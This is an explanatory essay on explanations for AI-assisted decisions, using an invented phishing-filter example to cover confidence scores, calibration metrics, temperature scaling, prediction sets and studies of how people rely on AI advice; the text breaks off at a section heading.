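# Confidence Scores, Word Highlighting and Concepts as Explanations of AI Predictions for Human Decision-Makers

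## Three explanations of one prediction, and how their help is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, give the examples of models that predict hospital readmission, which help doctors plan care, and models that estimate the risk of reoffending, which help judges decide on bail. The model is often a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort each new input into one of a fixed set of classes. Classifiers make mistakes, so designers often show extra information beside the recommendation to help the person judge it. Explainable AI is the research field that develops and tests these additions. For text, designers can show a percentage for how likely the answer is to be right, colour the words that influenced it, or list the recognisable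 ideas, called concepts, that the model detected.

### One email, three displays

In an invented example, an email reads, in full, "Account closes today, reply now". A mail filter labels it as phishing, an attempt to trick the reader into handing over passwords or money. A clerk who manages a shared inbox and knows nothing about machine learning has to delete the email or pass it to a colleague.

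One version of the software shows the clerk "Phishing, 90%". This is a confidence score, the system's stated probability that its prediction is correct. Its usefulness depends on calibration, which here means that the filter is right for about nine in ten of the emails it marks 90%. The clerk cannot tell from the number alone whether the filter reacted to the deadline or to something irrelevant.

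Another version shows the email with "today" and "now" in dark red, "closes" in a paler red, and the other words almost uncoloured. This is relevance highlighting, which colours each word of an input by how much it contributed to the prediction. The clerk can see which words mattered, but not how often the filter is right about such emails.

The last version prints the short list "time pressure, threat of loss, request for a reply" under the label. Each entry is a concept, a property people have a name for, and the list shows what kind of thing the model recognised. "Time pressure" covers both "today" and "now", and would also cover "within the hour" in another message.

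A web host that shuts trial accounts at midnight could honestly send the same five words. The label would then be wrong, even if all three displays looked exactly as they do now. The clerk may have information that the filter lacks, such as whether the office has such an account, and this is a large part of the reason to leave the decision to a person.

The phrase "time pressure" does not occur in the email, so many systems get the list of concepts from the model's internal representation instead. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current text classifiers, turns the words into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the one before. The list at a given layer, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long, is the network's internal representation of the email at that layer. Its numbers are the coordinates of a point in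 a space with many dimensions. Training tends to put inputs that call for the same output near each other, so "Account closes today" and "Final notice, act within the hour" may end up close together although they share no words. The last layer computes the class score from the point's position. People can rarely interpret a single number, so methods for detecting concepts look for patterns across many of them, such as a direction in which emails with a deadline lie further out than emails without one.

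All three displays are local explanations, which means they explain one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole class or dataset, for example by ranking the words that most often push emails towards the phishing label. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) distinguishes understanding the entire trained model, with all its decision paths, from understanding its result on one input and small deviations from that input. A manager choosing between two filters would want a global explanation. The clerk has one message to deal with, and a true statement about phishing emails in general may not hold for it. Fok and Weld (2023) observe in *In Search of Verifiability* that experiments on decision-making have mostly used local explanations.

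### Faithfulness and plausibility

The dark red highlighting on "today" and "now" is plausible because most people have heard that fraudsters invent deadlines. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and separates it from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed. If the filter actually reacted to the missing greeting, the highlighting is plausible but unfaithful. If the filter had instead learned to react to commas because of an accident in the training data, and the display coloured the comma, the explanation would be faithful, though the clerk would find it absurd. It would also be useful, because it would expose a bad reason for the label.

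People cannot check faithfulness by looking at the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need an explanation, so a human rating measures plausibility. They add that better decisions do not prove faithfulness either, using the example of an imaginary system that highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and their decisions improve, although the highlights do not show how the system reached its predictions.

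Fok and Weld argue that, for a single isolated decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets the person check the answer. I think the two papers are compatible, because Jacovi and Goldberg discuss what an explanation claims about a model, while Fok and Weld discuss what it does for a decision. A test of faithfulness and an experiment on decisions therefore cannot replace each other. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a possible worst case is a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending score. That judge has been misinformed even if the ruling happens to be sound.

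### From accuracy to reliance

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to work alone, see the AI's recommendation, or see the recommendation with an explanation. Participants then work through cases whose correct answers the researchers already know. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge from photographs whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients on a plate. Participants without help got 46% right, those with a recommendation 68%, and those with a recommendation and an explanation 74%. Without the recommendation-only group, readers would credit the explanations with the whole 28-point gain, although the recommendation alone accounted for 22 points.

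Accuracy does not measure how people used the advice. The agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the AI's, comes a little closer, but it also counts decisions people would have made without the advice. Many researchers therefore ask people for an answer, show them the advice, and then ask for a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this procedure to older research on advice between people, in which a "judge" hears an "advisor" and decides what to do. Researchers can use the two answers to calculate the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) computes it as the number of decisions a person switched to agree with the system, divided by the number on which the person and the system initially disagreed.

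For estimates on a scale, the counterpart is the weight of advice, which is the distance between a person's first and final answers divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. If someone values an apartment at $1.0 million, sees a model's estimate of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, the weight of advice is 0.5.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build disagreement into the definition of reliance itself:

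reliance = Pr[final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ human's recommendation]

The vertical bar means "given that". Reliance is undefined when the person and the AI recommend the same thing, because we cannot tell from the final decision which of them the decision-maker followed.

Asking for a first answer can change the behaviour under study. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found that people who saw the workings of a pricing model corrected its mistakes better when they had first written down their own estimates. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and 20 of them used a procedure with several steps. A clerk who sees the email and the label together may well be less careful than the participants in those experiments.

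None of these counts of agreement and switching depends on whether the advice was good. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right; appropriate reliance avoids both. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a finer scheme for cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right. It gives two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases in which the person began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched.
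- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases in which the person began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

The finer scheme excludes cases in which the person and the AI began with the same wrong answer, while the older one counts them as over-reliance if the person keeps that answer. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each approach, so "over-reliance" can refer to different quantities in different papers.

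Results also need to be separated by whether the AI was right, because when it is right more often than not, people will improve the overall result just by following it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

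Complementarity is a harder standard to meet because the person and the AI together must be more accurate than either alone. Bansal and colleagues collected earlier experiments in which explanations had improved people's performance and found that the AI alone would have done even better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone scored 87.0%.

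### Ten emails, two clerks

Suppose the filter labels ten emails and gets eight right. Two clerks, Ines and Omar, first write down their own answers, which happen to be identical. They agree with the filter on six emails, all correctly. They disagree with it on the other four, where the filter is right about two and the clerks about two, so each clerk alone would also score eight out of ten. Ines then adopts the filter's label every time. Omar keeps all his own answers, so he overrules both of the filter's errors and two of its correct labels. The last column of the table shows a clerk who switches to the filter's label exactly when the filter is right.

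| Measure | Ines | Omar | Ideal clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreement fraction | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Switch fraction | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Over-reliance (wrong labels followed) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Under-reliance (right labels rejected) | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RAIR | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| RSR | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

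Ines and Omar both score 80%, so an experiment that reported only accuracy would not distinguish them, but Ines needs a reason to doubt the filter now and then, and Omar needs a reason to listen to it. Omar's 60% agreement with the filter is especially misleading, because the filter never changed his mind and his decisions would have been the same without it. Neither clerk achieves complementarity, although the ideal clerk shows that it was possible given the errors that person and filter made.

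Fok and Weld object to grading choices with hindsight, as the table does. Ines may have had no way to tell the filter's two errors from its eight successes. In their own example, a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure and defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, but this time the AI is wrong. Graded by outcome, this is over-reliance, though few people would call it a poor decision. Fok and Weld prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, which is appropriate when the person follows whichever party, themselves or the AI, they should expect to do better. But someone must then estimate which party that is, and must do so case by case for the standard to require more than blanket deference.

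Even perfect reliance does not guarantee good results. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is right, so they accept its correct answers and solve the rest themselves. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with the AI, and Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. Measures of reliance describe how a person treats advice, so accuracy has to be reported alongside them.

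### Trust ratings and forward simulation

Questionnaires are easier to run than experiments on decisions. Researchers ask participants how much they trust the system or whether an explanation helped, and the answers are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI also followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Self-reports therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in following advice. Even if the correlation were perfect, the questionnaire would measure only how often people followed the AI, not whether they were right to, so Ines would appear to be an ideal user.

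Buçinca and colleagues found that ratings and performance favoured different explanations. Their simulated AI justified its verdict on each plate of food with either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Participants trusted the AI more with the ingredient list (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), and 63% preferred that version. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the list and 63% of the time with the photographs. A designer who relied on the ratings would therefore have chosen the version that helped people correct fewer of the AI's errors.

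Forward simulation is a test in which people use an explanation to predict what the model will output. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) count a prediction as correct if it matches the model's output, "regardless of the true output". A clerk who has worked out that the filter flags every email containing "today" can therefore predict its labels perfectly without knowing whether a given email is fraudulent.

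The test is also easy to run badly, because many explanations reveal the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, guarded against this by having participants study one set of examples and predict the model's outputs on another, before and after seeing explanations of the first set. They also balanced the cases by whether the model was right, so that nobody could succeed by guessing the true answer. None of the five methods they tried clearly improved people's predictions on movie reviews. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, raised accuracy by about 11 points on tables of personal data. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped. The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, so the result may not apply to a clerk.

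When Buçinca and colleagues ran their food task as a simulation test, participants correctly predicted the AI's verdict 64% of the time with either explanation. The gap in catching errors appeared only when people had to make the decision themselves. The researchers suggest that a simulation test forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can skip it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared the two abilities in one experiment. They asked 1,250 people to price New York apartments and gave most of these people a model to help. Participants who saw a simple formula with two inputs were the best at predicting the model's prices, but they followed those prices no more closely than people whose model had eight inputs and a hidden formula. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. Participants who could see a formula,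 whether with two inputs or eight, stayed closer to the mistaken price than those who could not. In a later experiment, the researchers added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference nearly disappeared. This suggests that the visible formula had drawn attention away from the apartment itself.

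## How a confidence score is produced and calibrated

The percentage on the clerk's screen begins as a sum. A logistic classifier, one of the simplest programs for sorting text, stores a number called a weight for each word it knows. It adds up the weights of the words in an email, together with a fixed starting value called the intercept. Positive weights push the email towards the phishing label and negative weights push it away. Suppose the intercept is −1.0 and the weights are 0.4 for "account", 0.8 for "closes", 0.9 for "today", 1.1 for "reply" and 0.2 for "now". For "Account closes today, reply now" the classifier computes

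z = −1.0 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 1.1 + 0.2 = 2.4

This raw score is called the logit. The logistic function turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.4)) ≈ 0.92

This filter would therefore display "Phishing, 92%", slightly more than the filter in the opening example. A logit of zero gives 50%, and each unit above that adds less than the one before, so raising the logit from 2.4 to 3.4 only raises the score from 92% to 97%. An email with none of the five words would have a logit equal to the intercept, −1.0, which gives a phishing probability of 27%. The filter would then display "Legitimate, 73%", because the confidence score is the probability of the displayed label.

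The weights, which can also serve as an explanation of the label, come from training. The training program adjusts them to reduce a penalty called the negative log-likelihood, which for each email is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the true label. The penalty for our email is about 0.08 if it is phishing and about 2.5 if it is honest, so the penalty is large when the model is confident and wrong. A neural network usually turns logits into probabilities in a similar way. Its last layer produces one logit per class, and the softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The largest probability is the confidence score.

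### Calibration and its error

Nothing in this arithmetic guarantees that the filter is right about 92% of the emails it marks 92%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

Pr[prediction is correct | confidence = p] = p, for every p from 0 to 1

One email is not enough to check whether a confidence score is calibrated, because the email either is phishing or is not. Few emails share exactly the same score, so researchers group predictions into bins, such as those with scores between 80% and 90%. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were correct. A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the average confidence. A perfectly calibrated system lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one lies below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions are in each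 bin, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may be based on only a few emails.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a filter makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 75 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half of the predictions, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075. Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error where the worst case matters more than the average. It is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.15.

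ECE has two weaknesses. First, it does not show whether the filter is overconfident or underconfident in a given bin. If 75 of the 60% predictions had also been right, the filter would be underconfident in that bin and overconfident in the other, and the ECE would be just 0.15 overall. Second, ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. If a researcher put all 200 predictions from the same example into one wide bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 75%, and the ECE would be zero.

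*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on the Brier score because ECE depends on the choice of bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A prediction made with 90% confidence has a squared difference of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

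### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that neural networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated. On a standard collection of photographs in 100 classes, an older network with five layers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%, while a more accurate one with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.53%. They proposed, without claiming to have proved it, that once a large network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, it can reduce the training penalty further only by becoming more confident about them. In one training run, the share of wrong answers on new photographs fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on those photographs rose.

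Temperature scaling, the remedy they recommended, divides the logit by a number T, the temperature, before converting it to a probability. With a temperature of 2, the logit of our email becomes 2.4 / 2 = 1.2, which the logistic function turns into 0.77. The clerk would see "Phishing, 77%" instead of 92%. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and one below 1 makes the scores more extreme. A very high temperature pushes every score in a two-class system towards 50%. To choose T, engineers leave the trained network unchanged, run it on labelled examples held out of training, and pick the value with the lowest penalty.

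The method reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. The gains on text were less even. The error fell from 8.02% to 4.11% for a network that sorted news articles into 20 categories, and from 6.63% to 1.84% for one that judged whether sentences were positive or negative. The method did not help on a collection of Reuters articles, where the error was already below 1%.

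A single temperature cannot correct each bin separately. In the example with 200 predictions, a confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or 75%, exactly the share of those predictions that were correct. But the same temperature lowers the 60% predictions, which were already accurate, to about 55%. The ECE falls from 0.075 to about 0.025. Histogram binning, an older method, would replace each score with the share of correct predictions in its bin, which would remove all the calibration error in this example. On real data, its many separate estimates can fit noise in a small sample, and Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling did better on most of their image tasks.

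Dividing by T never changes the label, since a positive logit stays positive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling therefore cannot reduce accuracy. It also describes Platt scaling, which replaces the logit z with a × z + b and reduces to temperature scaling for two classes when b is zero. An engineer who finds that a filter consistently overestimates phishing could use a negative b to lower all the phishing scores, which would change the label of some emails near 50%.

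### Calibration without discrimination

A well-calibrated confidence score doesn't necessarily show which predictions need a second look. An email filter that is right 70% of the time and displays "70%" beside every email has a calibration error of zero, but its wrong predictions get the same score as its correct ones. Another filter, also right 70% of the time, might display 90% on half the emails and 50% on the other half, and be right at those rates. It is equally well calibrated, but a clerk can follow its predictions with some assurance on the first half and ask a colleague about the second.

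The two filters differ in discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for the filter that always displays 70%, the same as for random scores, and 1 for perfect separation. A filter can also discriminate well without being calibrated. If a filter displayed 99% whenever it was right and 98% whenever it was wrong, its AUROC would be 1, but a clerk who took the percentages at face value would trust all its errors.

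The Brier score depends on both properties. It is 0.21 for the filter that always displays 70% and 0.17 for the one that separates emails into 90% and 50%, although both have an ECE of zero. Temperature scaling cannot turn the first filter into the second, because in a two-class system emails with the same phishing score still have the same score after scaling. Emails with different scores stay in the same order.

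### Changed data and subgroups

Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used to choose the temperature come from the same distribution as the cases the system will later process. For a mail filter, this soon stops being true. Suppose an office received 100 emails last year that scored about 90%, and 90 of them were phishing. This year it receives the same mix again, but a web host also starts sending legitimate notices about trial accounts, and 100 of these arrive with the same wording and the same score. Now 90 of the 200 emails scored at 90% are phishing, which is only 45%. The filter still computes its scores the same way, so the clerk can't tell from the display that anything has changed.

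Language models are also less well calibrated on questions unlike their training data. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 17.62% on test questions that resembled the training data and 30.53% on questions that did not. A training stage designed to improve calibration reduced these figures to 9.67% and 18.19%, but the error on unfamiliar questions was still almost twice as large. Some of that gap may be because the unfamiliar questions were harder.

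A confidence score can also be calibrated on average but too low for one group and too high for another. Suppose the filter gives 100 emails a score of 90%, half of them in English and half in French, and classifies 49 of the English emails and 41 of the French ones correctly. The score matches the overall accuracy of 90%, but the filter is right on 98% of the English emails and only 82% of the French ones. A clerk who handles only the French mail would therefore see a score that is too high. Engineers can measure the error and choose a temperature separately for each group if they know which groups matter and have enough labelled emails from each.

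Calibration can also differ between hard and easy cases. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 language models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the actual probability from official life tables. For the one-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average when the actual figure was 9.6%, and for the 20-year range they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Confidence changes less than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. These models would therefore seem overconfident to a user with mostly hard cases and underconfident to a user with mostly easy ones.

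### Confidence from the probabilities of words

A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word, and does not by default show how likely the whole answer is to be right. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts the methods for obtaining a confidence score into three groups: using the probabilities of the tokens, asking the model to state its confidence, and comparing several answers to the same question.

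Token probabilities are closest to the logistic example. Before generating each token, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If a developer asks the model whether our email is phishing and allows only "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" can serve as the confidence score.

A confidence score for a longer answer has to combine many probabilities. Multiplying them would tend to give longer answers lower scores, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. Villavicencio and colleagues do this for single words by averaging the log probabilities of a word's pieces. If a model splits "uncertainty" into three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the geometric mean is 0.6, and the display shows an uncertainty of 40% for the word. Uncertainty highlighting colours the words of an answer according to such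 numbers.

The probability a model gives to a particular wording can differ from the probability that its content is true. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which could answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each wording gets only part of the total probability, even if the model would never name another city. Written reasoning can instead make the probability too high. Michael and colleagues note that once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" becomes very likely in the final line, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

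The text before an answer affects the answer's token probabilities, even when the answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five small open models on four sets of questions and measured the token probabilities of each answer in different contexts. The contexts included the bare question and the original prompt, which asked for a guess and the probability that it was correct. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set.

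| Score for the same answers | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The context raised the average token score from 0.149 to 0.732. Scores that had mostly been too low became too high, and because the two errors happened to be about the same size, the ECE barely changed. The original prompt also improved the ranking of right over wrong answers in all 20 combinations. Given these results, a claim that token probabilities beat stated confidence, or the reverse, means little unless the researchers report the prompt.

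### Confidence that the model states

Many commercial systems do not reveal token probabilities, but any of them can be asked for a percentage, which the model generates as text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training on text teaches a model to imitate how people express certainty, but not how often such statements are correct. Some of the evidence fits this argument well. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the percentages from models without extended reasoning were multiples of five, as people's estimates often are. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report almost complete confidence more than 90% of the time, whether right or wrong.

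The argument is overstated for stronger models. In the life-expectancy test, the stated confidence of five reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability, compared with 0.48 for the other six models. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others. But the models may have seen the life tables in training, and few everyday questions have such a clear numerical basis. Across all the question sets in that study, the 11 models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time.

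ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions required exact calculation or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some concerned facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses among the four options and always states 25%. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of the newest models in the test.

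The Brier score, which the researchers treat as a measure of calibration, also rewards correct answers. A person who guesses at random and states 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated but still scores far worse than the leading models. The ranking therefore reflects both how often a model is correct and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so a high rank does not establish a low calibration error. The five models ranked below the guesser would each have scored better by choosing at random and stating 25% confidence.

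Stated confidence is much less reliable on very hard questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* asks models 2,500 specialist questions and records an answer and a confidence estimate for each. Its calibration error is a root mean square, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than ECE does. In August 2025 the errors ranged from 34 to 89 percentage points, and the most accurate model answered 25% of the questions correctly with an error of 50 points. In Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* results of 1 May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 46% correctly with an error of 51 points, GPT-5.4 Pro 44% with 38 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 36% with 47 points. Accuracy had risen considerably, but none of these three errors was below the lowest of August 2025. The organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. This selects for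 cases where a model is confidently wrong, so the errors are probably larger than users would meet in ordinary work.

More reasoning has not consistently made confidence scores more reliable. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research in which a larger reasoning budget made models more overconfident, with accuracy falling sharply while confidence stayed high.

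### Confidence from repeated answers

A developer can also ask a model the same question many times. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the answers can differ. If the model labels our email as phishing in eight runs out of ten, the developer can report 80% confidence. For free text, another program first groups answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.

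Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why such a score should be calibrated in a base model, one that has only learned to predict text. Suppose the model's most common answer to some type of question makes up 70% of its samples but is right only 60% of the time. Giving that answer slightly less probability would reduce the model's training penalty, and training should make such an easy improvement. The theory requires that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered directly. Calibration was no longer reliable after the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, or when a base model reasoned in writing first.

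Most people use AI assistants, and agreement among an assistant's repeated answers can be a poor guide to whether they are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computing course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, sampling each question 50 times. On difficult science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate, but its samples reached that level of agreement less often, and the majority answer was wrong in 36% of the cases where they did. An exploratory check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, also found overconfidence in the strongest ones.

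Repeated sampling reveals only errors that vary from one run to the next. If a model has learned to treat every deadline as a sign of fraud, it will call the web host's legitimate notice phishing 50 times out of 50. Ding also found that part of the agreement on the science questions came from a preference for certain answer positions. In this study, written reasoning improved calibration, reducing the ECE of GPT-4.1 mini from 0.30 to 0.22. This does not contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, whose theory gave no reason to expect an assistant to be well calibrated to begin with.

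Ding compared all three sources on 50 of the science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. The ECE was 0.30 for agreement, 0.32 for stated confidence and 0.39 for a token-based score, the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was correct. These differences are too small to show which source is best calibrated, given so few questions and readable confidence statements for only 39 of them. Errors of this size would still be serious for the clerk, who might see a score of 90% on answers that are right 60% of the time.

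### Prediction sets

A display can also show a list of possible labels instead of a percentage. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for building lists that contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In a simple version, an engineer takes 99 labelled emails that the filter did not train on and records the probability the filter gave each email's true label. The tenth-lowest of these probabilities becomes the cutoff. For a new email, the display shows every label with a probability at or above the cutoff.

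Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. Our email has probabilities of 0.92 for phishing and 0.08 for legitimate, so the clerk sees only "phishing". An email with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 gets both labels, which shows the clerk that the filter cannot rule out either one. With two classes, the set can only contain one label or both, but a filter that also recognised invoices, advertisements and newsletters could narrow five possibilities down to two.

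The method guarantees that at least 90% of the sets will contain the true label, on average over new emails and over the choice of the 99. The guarantee holds even if the filter's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor filter will produce larger sets. The new emails must come from the same source as the 99, so the web host's new notices would invalidate the guarantee, just as they make a confidence score unreliable. Because the guarantee holds only on average, the sets for French emails could contain the true label far less often than those for English ones.

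The 90% guarantee does not apply to the single-label sets on their own either, although a clerk is most likely to act on those. Suppose that out of 100 emails, 40 receive both labels and 60 receive one. The 40 two-label sets always contain the true label. If 10 of the single labels are wrong, 90 of the 100 sets contain the true label, as guaranteed, but the single labels are right only 50 times out of 60, or 83%.

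## How people use confidence scores

A confidence score helps the clerk only if it changes the right decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 72 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight attributes of each person, such as age and occupation, and how many people in ten with each attribute earned that much. The researchers added these figures so that participants would be nearly as good at the task as the AI. Participants earned five cents for a correct final answer and lost two for a wrong one.

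After 20 practice cases, each participant worked through 40 more. For each one, they made their own prediction, saw information from the AI, and then chose which prediction to submit. The researchers drew eight cases from each of five bands of AI confidence between 50% and 100%, so uncertain cases were more common than in a random sample. Half of the participants saw the score, phrased as the model being correct "N times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had checked that the scores were well calibrated.

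Participants who did not see the confidence score switched to the AI's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw the score switched much more often when it was above 80%, and seemed to switch a little less often when it was below 60%. The same pattern appeared in groups that had to hand a case to the AI without seeing its prediction. Some participants knew that their model ignored marital status, the most informative attribute, but they relied on the model as much as others relied on the full one. This was reasonable, because leaving out the attribute lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%.

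Final decisions were no more accurate with the score than without it. On the selected cases, participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the score did not help because the same cases were hard for both people and the model. When the AI's confidence was high, participants usually agreed with it already, so they had few answers to change. When its confidence was low, they had good reason to doubt it, but their own answers were no better.

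The same thing could happen with emails. Suppose the filter gives 100 emails a score of 95%, and the clerk disagrees about eight of them. If the filter is right about seven of the eight, a clerk who switches every time gets six more right. On another 100 emails, scored at 55%, the filter is right about 55 and the clerk about 52. A clerk who overruled the filter on all of these would get three fewer right, even though the low score was accurate. To do better, the clerk would need other knowledge, such as whether the office has an account with the web host.

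Zhang and colleagues then tested whether an explanation could serve the same purpose as a confidence score. They showed nine new participants a chart with a bar for each attribute, whose length and colour indicated how strongly the attribute pushed the prediction above or below $50,000. The researchers reasoned that no bar would stand out in uncertain cases, which might make people more cautious. But participants switched to the AI's prediction about equally often at all confidence levels, much like the group that had seen only the prediction. Their final accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the other groups. The two comparison groups, taken from the first experiment, also had nine people each, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

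### How strongly the score sways people

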